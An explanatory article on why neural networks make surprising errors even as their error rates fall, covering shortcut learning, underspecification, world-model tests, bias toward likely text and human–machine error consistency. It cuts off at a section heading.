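# Why neural networks keep making surprising errors as their error rates fall, and whether a different technology would change this

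## What does it mean for a machine to fail in a surprising way?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. Chatbots, image classifiers, driverless cars and the strongest game-playing programs all rely on them. These systems now match or beat people on many tests, but they also fail on cases that almost anyone would find easy. Researchers disagree about whether such failures will fade as the systems improve or are inherent to neural networks.

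In a widely shared example from February 2026, people on social media asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away (100 metres in some versions) to wash their car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. According to Punto Informatico's *Chatbot in crisi*, an Italian news report, ChatGPT and Copilot recommended walking, while Google's Gemini did better. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model once, and 42 chose walking, citing fuel, efficiency and the environment.

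A surprising error is one that nobody would expect from a person with the same record of success, and that we had no reason to predict from the system's own record. The car-wash answer was surprising because the same systems write working software and solve competition problems, and we would not expect a person who can do those things to leave the car at home. A wrong answer to an open research problem in mathematics would have surprised nobody. Whether an error is surprising also depends on who sees it and when, because new instances of a weakness stop being surprising once the weakness is common knowledge. People also give silly answers. In Wunderlich's comparison, only 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same two choices chose to drive.

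Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why such errors are hard to manage. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. Their mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus question wrong will usually get others wrong too, and become more frequent when they are tired or distracted. People who are out of their depth will also often admit it. Institutions have designed safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and hospital staff mark the limb before an operation. According to the paper, language models make mistakes at seemingly random points across all topics, and sound just as confident when they do. Checking that a model can list what makes a product profitable therefore doesn't ensure that it will keep track of what money is.

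The essay contains no measurements, and its argument depends heavily on the word "seemingly". Model after model gave the same wrong answer to the car-wash question for the same reason, so those errors were not random. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this pattern salience bias. A prominent but irrelevant detail, here the distance, leads the model to do a calculation and overlook the task's precondition. They wrote more than a thousand questions that exploit this bias, so a failure can be regular enough to reproduce on demand and still surprise users. Schneier and Sanders themselves acknowledge that some of the odd behavior is humanlike, since rewording a question changes people's answers to pollsters as well as a model's answers.

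### How a network learns, and what an error rate measures

A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies and combines those numbers and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as a breed of dog or a probability for each possible next word. The numbers the network multiplies by are called its weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, had about 175 billion of them.

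Training consists of adjusting the weights. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the procedure for language models in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). The network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing, for instance "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", and assigns a probability to each word in its vocabulary. Suppose the missing word was "deserved". An algorithm called back-propagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and a separate program, the optimiser, shifts the weights slightly so that "deserved" would get a higher probability next time. The same step then repeats over an enormous body of text. In symbols, training looks for weights *w* that make this average small:

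L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, w) + ℓ(x₂, w) + … + ℓ(xₙ, w)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the examples and ℓ is the error on one of them. For next-word prediction, ℓ is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the true word, so a probability of one half gives an error of about 0.7 and a probability of one in a hundred gives an error of about 4.6. A kind of case that makes up a large share of the examples has a large share of the influence on the weights, and the sum has no term for a case that appears in no example.

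Chatbots go through further stages after this one. Human workers choose the best of several responses, and developers give the model problems and reward it for good solutions. These stages change what the developer rewards, but they still adjust the weights on a chosen set of cases.

A researcher who wants to find the source of an odd error can separately vary the network's architecture, its training data and its training objective. The architecture is the network's structure, including the number of layers and how they connect. Most language models use an architecture called the transformer, which processes sequences. The training data are the examples the network learns from, and the objective is the quantity that training tries to minimise or maximise, such as the error in predicting the next word. If the car-wash answer comes from a gap in the training data, a few thousand well-chosen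 examples should fix it. If it arises because next-word prediction rewards whatever usually follows a mention of a short distance, more text of the same kind may not help much, and a developer would have to change the objective. A fault in the architecture could remain after both changes.

The training distribution is the range of cases that a network's training examples come from, together with how often each kind occurs. An error rate is the share of wrong answers over a stated set of cases, which in the usual test come from that same distribution. Because it is an average, it can hide consistent failure on rare cases. If one kind of case turns up once in 10,000 and a network gets every instance wrong, those failures add 0.01 percentage points to its error rate. Its developers could bring the total down from 2% to 1% without fixing any of them. Mitchell also points out that accuracy on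 a test does not show whether the network would still answer correctly if the questions were slightly reworded.

A context is unfamiliar if it is rare in the training distribution or absent from it, and it can differ from a familiar task in only one feature. Mitchell cites a school arithmetic problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Researchers at Apple added the remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The total is 190 with or without the remark, but the models they tested did substantially worse on problems altered in this way.

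The car-wash question may be unfamiliar in the same way. Plenty of text discusses car washes and whether short trips are worth driving, but Punto Informatico remarks that nobody writes articles on how to bring the car along, because it is obvious. Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, also asks in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* whether the models had ever encountered a question of this kind. Unfamiliarity is only a plausible guess, because outsiders cannot search the training text of the leading chatbots. The explanation would also be circular if the only evidence that the question was unfamiliar were that models got it wrong. Even if it was unfamiliar, the models do not seem to have lacked the relevant facts. Wu and colleagues could often elicit the relevant common sense from a model once they removed the misleading framing, and Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture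 Determines Reasoning Quality*, got mostly correct answers from a model that had failed every time by making it state the task before answering.

### The argument that surprising errors will continue

With these terms in place, the case for expecting more such errors takes five steps:

1. Training constrains a network's behaviour only where there are examples.
2. Where the examples leave room, the solution that the network arrives at differs from the one that people use.
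3. People predict a machine's failures by analogy with people.
4. A falling average error rate is weak evidence about rare cases.
5. Therefore surprising errors will continue, even as error rates fall.

Experiments can test most of this. Training affects a network's output even on cases that have no term in the sum, because all cases share the same weights. An adjustment made for one sentence changes the output for millions of others. Researchers call this carry-over generalisation, and without it no chatbot could respond sensibly to a sentence that wasn't in its training examples. The claim about examples is therefore defensible only in a weaker form, which is that the constraint weakens as cases get further from the examples, at a rate that has to be measured.

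The argument depends on the empirical claim that networks solve problems differently from people. If networks arrived at the human solution, gaps in their training would produce human mistakes, which we would expect. But many settings of the weights fit the same examples equally well, and a learning system's tendency to learn some of them rather than others, its inductive bias, need not resemble ours. It may learn a shortcut, a rule such as "short distance, so walk" that works on the training distribution and fails elsewhere.

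The claim about analogy is about how users think, and users can learn. Someone who has watched chatbots make mistakes for a year will predict their failures better than a newcomer. The claim about averages is correct as arithmetic, since a network with a low error rate can still fail on every case of a rare kind. But this may not happen in practice, because whatever improves a network on common cases may improve it on rare ones too.

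The conclusion also assumes, as the four premises do not, that people will keep giving these systems cases that the training did not cover. In a narrow enough setting, they might not. The phrase "will continue" also does not specify a rate, so someone could accept every premise and still expect the errors to become so rare that few people ever encounter one.

### From a "jagged frontier" to "jagged intelligence"

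The usual name for this unevenness comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in using it. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as devising new products, consultants with AI finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. On a business problem selected to be beyond the model's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution than those without AI. The "jagged technological frontier" is the line between these two kinds of task, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard can lie on opposite sides of it.

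This is some of the better evidence that people misjudge where machines will fail, but it comes from one problem chosen for the purpose, so it cannot show how often the misjudgement does harm. In the journal version, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) explicitly define jaggedness relative to expectations based on human capabilities, and report that the consultants tended to rely on the AI too much. Over-reliance is consistent with the idea that people reason about machines by analogy with people, but also with haste or deference to a fluent answer.

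"Frontier" became "intelligence" on 25 July 2024, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe models that solve complex mathematical problems but struggle with very simple ones. His example was a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. *Phrase* (O'Toole, 2026), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reproduces the exchange that followed. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consultancy study, replied three minutes later with a link to the paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it. Karpathy's post still shifted the emphasis from the work that people do with a model to single questions that a child could answer. In a passage that The Indian Express quotes, he wrote that people's knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to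 adulthood.

In June 2026 Mitchell adopted the phrase, introducing it to her readers as a new term for strong performance on some problems and surprising failure on similar ones. She emphasizes that one skill in a person often predicts related skills, while in these systems it does not. Jaggedness in her sense is a property of a whole profile of abilities, whereas a surprising error is a single event. A jagged profile would produce no surprises if it were completely mapped, but nobody has such a map for any large model.

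### The main positions

The best-known explanation is that the systems generalise poorly. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*) that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. We expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks today's models are like the first, only more so. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows far less, but would not make the mistakes the models make.

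This is an expert's judgement in conversation, not based on an experiment, and Sutskever offered another explanation that may account for part of the same evidence. Developers who want good scores at release may, without quite meaning to, design their training exercises around the public tests. Scores would then be higher than the models' ability warrants, and the failures would look stranger than they are.

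Mitchell agrees that generalisation is the weak point, and attributes it to the way language models learn, by passively predicting text without bodies, curiosity or any stake in the outcome. Others expect better data, larger models and longer reasoning to fill the gaps one by one. They point to evidence such as Hay's observation, in the IBM article, that the car-wash failures came mostly from smaller models or from models with extended "thinking" switched off. Sutskever doubts that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, but he has not given up on neural networks and is looking for a better way to train them. A third camp wants a different technology, or at least systems that learn from more than language. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote, in a line Mitchell quotes, that a system trained on language alone "will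 never approximate human intelligence", even if trained until the heat death of the universe.

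## Why do neural networks arrive at different solutions from people?

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when position no longer predicted shape. It had learned a shortcut, using the object's position where most people would have used its shape.

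A network could tell the stars from the moons in the training pictures in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test uses new pictures from the training distribution, so it can reveal that a network has only memorised its examples. It can't show which of the three rules the network learned, because they all give the same answer on every test picture. To find that out, a researcher has to move or resize the objects. Position is a shortcut because it works on the ordinary test but fails when the objects are moved.

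Nothing in the pictures indicates that classifying by shape is the correct rule. People choose it because they have spent years watching objects move around without turning into other objects. The network started from random weights and learned only from the pictures.

Animals and people take shortcuts too. A student who memorises a history book can do better on a multiple-choice exam than one who understands the period. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, although the rat's retina barely supports colour vision. The rats were telling the paints apart by smell. The experimenters had assumed that an animal that succeeds at a colour task must be using colour, and Geirhos and colleagues think people make the same kind of assumption about networks.

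### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell cows from camels. In 95% of the training photographs, cows stand on grass and camels on sand, so a rule that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. A rule that uses the animal's shape is right 90% of the time, because some animals are half hidden or facing the camera. The developer tests both rules on ordinary photographs and on a set where 95% of the cows stand on sand and 95% of the camels on grass.

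| Rule | Ordinary test | Match reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 95% | 5% |
| Shape | 90% | 90% |

On the ordinary test the background rule looks better, and a developer choosing between two finished classifiers would pick it.

If the two rules make their mistakes independently, a network would do no better by using both cues than by using the background alone. The rules disagree on 14% of the ordinary photographs. The background rule is right on 9.5% and the shape rule is right on 4.5%, so when they disagree, the background rule has a 68% chance of being right (9.5 divided by 14). The best possible combination of the two cues therefore gives the same label as the background rule on every photograph, and its accuracy also falls to 5% when the match is reversed. A network that did this would have no fault in its learning procedure, because the developer asked only for few errors on the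 training distribution, and the network would have made as few as the two cues allow.

Real classifiers behave in a similar way. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that recognise cows on grassland but not on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. They also cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It could identify a scan's hospital system almost perfectly, for example from a metal token in the image. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so identifying the hospital was a good way to predict the diagnosis.

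### The ruler in the photograph

The best-known medical example involves skin cancer. Dermatologists sometimes place a ruler beside a lesion to record its size. According to *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a review article, one algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because images with rulers were more likely to show cancer in its data. The review credits the finding to a 2017 paper in Nature on a skin cancer classifier and does not give the size of the effect.

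*Skin Deep Unlearning* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2021) measured the effect of rulers in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained a network on a set of skin photographs that they had deliberately skewed, removing the benign lesions that had rulers and adding many altered copies of the malignant ones that had them. They then tested the network on 130 lesions, once plain and once with a ruler superimposed. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. The AUC was 0.999 on the plain photographs and 0.831 with the rulers. The lesions were the same, so the rulers caused the drop. But the researchers had made the link between rulers and cancer much stronger than it is in the original collection. Their result shows that a network will use rulers when they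 strongly predict cancer in its training data, but not how much ordinary classifiers rely on them.

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) used unskewed collections and removed the lesion instead. They blacked it out, then covered its outline with a box, and then enlarged the box to hide the lesion's size, which removed about 70% of the picture. Networks trained and tested on what remained still scored above 67% AUC, the average of 157 German dermatologists on a benchmark of whole images. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists judged different pictures. The experiment shows only that the surroundings contain usable information about the diagnosis. A network trained on whole photographs might use the lesion and ignore the rest.

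Evidence from inside a trained network comes closer to settling this. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found a component in a melanoma classifier that responds to measurement scale bars. The classifier used it slightly more for "melanoma" than for other diagnoses. Another component, which responds to blue sticking plasters, counted strongly towards the other diagnoses. Heat maps showing which parts of an image most affected a network's output are weaker evidence. In *CAMEO* (2026), such maps consistently highlighted a ruler in the corner of pictures from a standard dataset, but the mapping method reacts strongly to sharp, high-contrast edges.

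A ruler can also push a network's diagnosis either way, depending on who collected the photographs, and even a doctor who knows a great deal about melanoma can't guess which. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites earlier research in which rulers tended to appear with benign lesions and black frames around the picture with malignant ones. In its own count, frames appeared in about 26% of malignant cases and 5% of benign ones.

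Some shortcuts don't need a real relationship between the image and the answer. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which Schilling, Hill and Koback found that a model could seemingly tell from knee X-rays whether the patient drank beer, although knees contain no such information. One of the researchers said that calling this cheating, though tempting, "anthropomorphizes the technology", since the model had found a way to do its task that need not be a person's way.

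### Why training settles on one rule rather than another

In the cow example, the network learns the background rule because that rule is more accurate. In the star and moon example, shape, position and size all fit the training pictures perfectly, so which one the network learns depends on its inductive bias. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to the architecture, the training data, the training objective and the optimiser. The network that learned position had an architecture in which every pixel connects separately to the next layer. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over the image, so it could not have taken that shortcut.

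Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones, and often to stop once it has found them. Geirhos and colleagues cite several studies that found it in stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights after each small batch of examples. Which rules are simple depends on the network and may not match what people find simple. A network can detect a patch of green from a few neighbouring pixels, but to detect the outline of a cow it must combine information from distant parts of the picture. People see the outline without effort, so they may not realise that the network had an easier rule available. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks classified it as an elephant.

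The usual training objective strengthens this tendency. Classifiers are normally trained with cross-entropy, which language models also use to predict the next word. Under cross-entropy, the size of the correction that an example produces at the network's output is 1 minus the probability the network gave the right label. At the start of training, a network gives a cow on grass a probability of about 0.5, so the correction is 0.5. Once it has learned the background rule, the probability is about 0.95 and the correction is 0.05. Most of the photographs that could have taught it about shape now barely change the weights. Exceptions such as a cow on sand still produce large corrections, but a big network can memorise them one at a time. In this sense, as Geirhos and colleagues write, cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

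Simplicity does not always determine which solution a network learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained groups of networks that were identical except for the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Networks in the same group scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, but they differed much more when the researchers changed the conditions, for example by corrupting the photographs or using retinal scans from a type of camera absent from training. The researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere.

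A developer who trains one network and releases it has in effect drawn one at random from such a group, and cannot tell from its test score whether it is one of the better ones. Simplicity bias would lead us to expect networks of the same kind to share shortcuts, but because of underspecification, two with the same test score can also fail on different things. Researchers can separately and directly measure whether machines make errors on the same cases as people.

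### Puzzles, taxi routes and orbits

Language models can also learn to produce correct sequences without learning what a person would call the task. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates this with the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence made up of 16 symbols for the starting board, the moves a program used to solve it, and a full stop. He then trained a small model of the type used in ChatGPT on a million of these sentences, all starting from random boards.

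The model failed on two of 3,000 new random boards. It cannot have memorised the solutions, since there are over ten trillion possible boards and none of the test boards had appeared in training. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It did much the same with a board that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

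Bhatia's explanation is that random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would contain, on average, a third of one. The model's training did include nearly finished boards a million times, because every training solution passes through one just before it ends, but no training sentence started with one. A person treats a board that is one move from the end as the same board however it came about, but the model apparently did not. The article describes a single small model built to explain an idea, so it is weak evidence of how common such gaps are, but the contents of the training data are known for certain.

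*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this point about equivalent positions into formal tests. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. If two journeys have reached the same junction and have the same destination, the same turns should be possible from then on. If they have reached different junctions, some sequence of turns should be possible from one but not the other. A model that had learned the street map would meet both conditions. The transformers nearly always suggested legal turns and found good routes, but they did poorly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a model's directions, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them passing over others.

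This mattered only when a journey left the usual route. When the researchers forced detours at a rate of only 1%, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds. A driver who knew the map would have found another route. Models trained on randomly generated journeys recovered a more accurate map than models trained on efficient ones, probably because random journeys include more combinations of streets and turns. This suggests that the transformer could have represented the map better, but that training on efficient journeys did little to encourage this.

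*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in physics. The researchers trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted future positions accurately. They then briefly trained it on a related task, predicting the forces on the planets, to see which regularities it would rely on. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravitation should have applied it to new cases. Instead, the force laws the researchers recovered from its predictions made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

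Predicting orbits does not require knowing about forces. Kepler described the planets' paths accurately decades before Newton explained them. The experiment therefore does not show that the model was bad at its task, but it does support Mitchell's point that skill at one task is not as good a sign of skill at related tasks in these systems as it is in people.

### The influence of likely words

Chatbots learn mostly by predicting text, and some strings of words are much more common in text than others, regardless of whether they are true. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this should affect chatbots' performance even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One test used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The same mechanical procedure decodes sense and nonsense equally well.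 GPT-4 decoded the message correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. It was better at shifts of 13 places, which people often use online to hide spoilers, than at shifts that hardly anyone uses. It was also better at multiplying a number by nine fifths and adding 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at a similar calculation with no everyday use. A person following written instructions would find the two equally easy.

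In 2024 McCoy and his co-authors repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems at length before answering. It did much better than earlier models and was less sensitive to how common the task was, but it still did better when the correct answer was a more probable piece of text. On the shift cipher, it got about 92% right for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable. Much stronger models have since replaced o1, so these figures are out of date, but they still show that further training for reasoning can raise accuracy on both kinds of message without making them equally easy.

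The cipher also differs from the cow example in that likely words are usually correct, and a reader making out a smudged letter relies on them too. The bias toward likely words only becomes a shortcut on tasks where the exact answer matters and is improbable. Such tasks are a small part of all text, so a model can become very good at predicting text and still keep the bias.

### A task in which every correct answer is known

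In a large model, nobody can list the intermediate quantities that a task requires, so when the model fails, it is hard to find out which ones it lacks. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, avoids this problem by inventing a game for which he can calculate all of these quantities. Each round presents a board of four records, each of which adds a weight to one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer is to predict what kind of board will come next, which requires the total in slot 1 and a memory of earlier boards.

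A board is low if the total in slot 1 is at most 12 units, high if it is at least 24, and neutral in between. A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board doesn't change it. With the switch off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With the switch on, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. After a neutral board, the correct prediction therefore depends on the last board that wasn't neutral, which may be many rounds back.

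Tsiokos trained three small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, to make this prediction from the records alone. He measured their average error as a divergence from the true probabilities, where zero is a perfect match. All three scored about 0.0003 bits or less. A predictor that knew the current board exactly but ignored everything before it would have scored 0.0135 bits.

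He then constructed 576 histories, each with a low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones, and looked for the worst prediction. Here he used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. The largest error was about 0.25 in each network, against a pass mark of 0.02. The two measures use different scales, so one cannot simply divide 0.25 by 0.0003. But the size of the error is easy to interpret, because the distance between the two correct sets of probabilities is:

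½ × (|1/2 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/2|) = 0.25

On its worst history, each network was about as wrong as if it had the switch in the wrong position. The predictor with no memory never did worse than 0.188. The average hides this partly because long neutral stretches are rare. A quarter of boards are neutral, so only about one in 65,000 runs of eight boards is entirely neutral.

To find out what the networks had learned about the lower layer, Tsiokos fitted simple classifiers, called probes, to the networks' internal values. In trained networks, a probe read the slot 1 total correctly on 97–98% of boards. Accuracy for the other four slots, which are not needed for the prediction, fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% after it. In a version of the game that used all five slots, probes could read all five. The networks seem to have organised their internal values around what the objective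 required, though a failed probe does not prove that the information is gone.

Even the slot 1 total was unreliable near the cutoffs, where it mattered most. In a later set of three networks, Tsiokos checked every possible combination of totals and counted the boards that each network treated as the wrong category. There were 473 such cases across the three networks, and 433 had totals within one unit of a cutoff. The networks differed only in their random seed, yet their counts were 58, 328 and 87, the kind of variation that D'Amour and colleagues described.

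Supplying the exact totals as an extra input helped a great deal but was not always enough. In the first study, all three networks that received the totals met every one of the author's criteria, while none of the three that worked from the records alone did. In two later studies with different training, two of three networks given the totals met the criteria, and then one of three.

Other experiments changed one thing at a time:

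- Tsiokos trained some networks to output the totals as well as the prediction. They misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When he fed their own totals into the prediction, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39.
- Exact totals produced 0, 0 and 2 misreadings when each possible total had its own input, and 317, 121 and 10 when the network received them as fractions.
- A network that calculated the totals perfectly lost most of that ability after a single further training step on the prediction alone. It then got only 13, 2 and 11 of 128 sampled boards right in the three runs.

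The first two experiments matter most for the argument about surprising errors because the networks being compared had the same training examples, so gaps in the examples cannot explain why some misread many more boards than others. How a network passes information from one part to another also made a difference. When Tsiokos added long neutral histories to the training examples, the errors on those histories became smaller, but none of the nine networks trained on the records alone passed.

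The study deserves some caution. It is the first version of a preprint by a single author, who also developed the theory that motivated the design. The networks have about 40,000 parameters (GPT-3 has several million times as many), and each condition has only three runs. Tsiokos says that the constructed histories show where failures occur but not how often they would occur in normal use, and that he cannot claim the results hold for other tasks or architectures. In a follow-up diagnosis, 42 histories exceeded his threshold, and 19 of them remained unexplained. One clear example is enough to show that a very low average error can coexist with complete failure on particular cases, so the study is good evidence for that, but it is weak evidence about why a large chatbot recommends walking to the car wash.

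### When networks learn the general rule

Networks sometimes learn a rule that works everywhere. The clearest cases come from work on grokking, the name that Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave to a sudden and very late improvement during training. They trained small transformers on part of the table for operations such as addition modulo a prime number, where the result wraps round like the hours on a clock. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on the rest of the table, as one would expect if they had memorised the examples. The researchers kept training them, and much later accuracy on the unseen entries rose to nearly 100%.

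Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network was doing. It had learned to add modulo 113 by turning each number into an angle and combining the angles with trigonometric identities. People don't add this way, but the method is correct for any pair of numbers in the table. Finding a different solution from people, the second step in the argument, is therefore not enough to produce surprising errors. The solution also has to give different answers on cases that people care about.

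The same preference for simplicity may explain both outcomes. In modular addition, the only obvious alternative to the general rule is to memorise the table entry by entry, which takes large weights. The researchers' training procedure penalised large weights, so it eventually favoured the general rule. In the photographs of cows, the simple rule is to use the background, so a preference for simple rules makes matters worse. The outcome depends on whether a simpler rule than the one we want also fits the examples.

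Addition modulo 113 also has only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the researchers held back a random selection of them for testing. Every test case therefore came from the same small table as the training examples, and the task has no equivalent of a cow on a beach or a closed street. In Geirhos and colleagues' terms, the late improvement takes a network from memorising to passing the ordinary test. The researchers had to analyse the network's internal workings to establish that it had the general rule.

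Neither condition is easy to check for a language model, because nobody can list all its possible inputs and there may be a simpler rule that nobody has thought of. A developer can still make a network more likely to learn the general rule by making the training task depend on it. The taxi models recovered more of the map when they were trained on wandering journeys, and Tsiokos's networks made all five totals readable when the prediction depended on all five.

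## Do machines and people get the same cases wrong?

The taxi routes and the simulated planets are single tasks that researchers chose to find out whether a network had learned what a person would. A more general test is to give people and networks the same cases and see whether they get the same ones wrong. Comparing their accuracy isn't enough, because if a person and a network each label 90 out of 100 pictures correctly, their errors may be on the same ten pictures or on twenty different ones.

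Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the overlap with a statistic they called error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to check how far two people's answers agree, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of cases that both systems get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share we would see if their errors had nothing to do with each other. For systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂, it is:

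expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two systems that are each 90% accurate, this comes to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If they agree on 82% of the pictures, kappa is therefore 0, although 82% sounds like a lot of agreement. If they agree on 90%, kappa is 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44. With 100 pictures and ten errors each, the possibilities run as follows:

| Errors in common | Observed agreement | Kappa |
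|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that kappa can be read as a rate of copying when the two accuracies are equal. A kappa of 0.44 is what we would get if one system copied the other's result on 44% of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

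A high kappa doesn't prove that two systems use the same method. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, sort a list in different ways but always give the same output. A low kappa is better evidence of a difference, but even two people who see in much the same way will misclassify different pictures, so the kappa between two people is the baseline for judging the kappa between a person and a network.

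### Networks agree with one another more than with people

On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both right about 96% of the time, which leaves few errors to compare. Geirhos and colleagues therefore relied mainly on altered pictures. One set of 1,280 gave each object the surface of another, like the cat with elephant skin. Two sets of 160 showed objects as line drawings or black silhouettes. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Sixteen convolutional networks, all trained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, classified the same pictures. The researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels into the same 16 categories.

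On the pictures with swapped surfaces, kappa averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was 0.080 for AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, so years of rising accuracy had not made the errors more like people's. Across the sixteen networks, accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted kappa with people on the silhouettes, but not on the swapped surfaces or the line drawings. On the ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks were less consistent with people, though that comparison used only two observers.

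The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system. Its kappa was 0.066 with people and 0.711 with ResNet-50. In all three experiments with altered pictures, networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks with different patterns of connections, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. If one of these networks gets a picture wrong, another probably will too, as we would expect if training leads them all to the same simple rules. Underspecification could still explain some of the differences between networks, since 0.793 is well short of 1.

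The kappa between two people is 0.331, so one person's mistakes are only a modest guide to another's, at least on strange pictures shown for a fifth of a second. People who judge a network by analogy with themselves are using a method that doesn't work very well even on other people.

The gap may arise because these networks learned from labels, whereas children learn to recognise objects without millions of them. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 ordinary networks with eight self-supervised ones, which learn to represent pictures without labels and use labels only to train a final classifying layer. Self-supervised and ordinary networks made errors on the same pictures about as consistently as networks of the same kind did. The average kappa between people was 0.32, but neither group of networks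 made errors like people's.

The wrong answers also differed. As the pictures got noisier, people spread their mistakes fairly evenly over the categories. ResNet-50 increasingly answered "knife", whatever the picture showed, and three self-supervised networks did the same with "clock". The experiment rules out labels as the main cause, but it provides little evidence about objectives in general, because the eight self-supervised networks all had the ResNet-50 architecture and closely related objectives.

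### Much larger training sets

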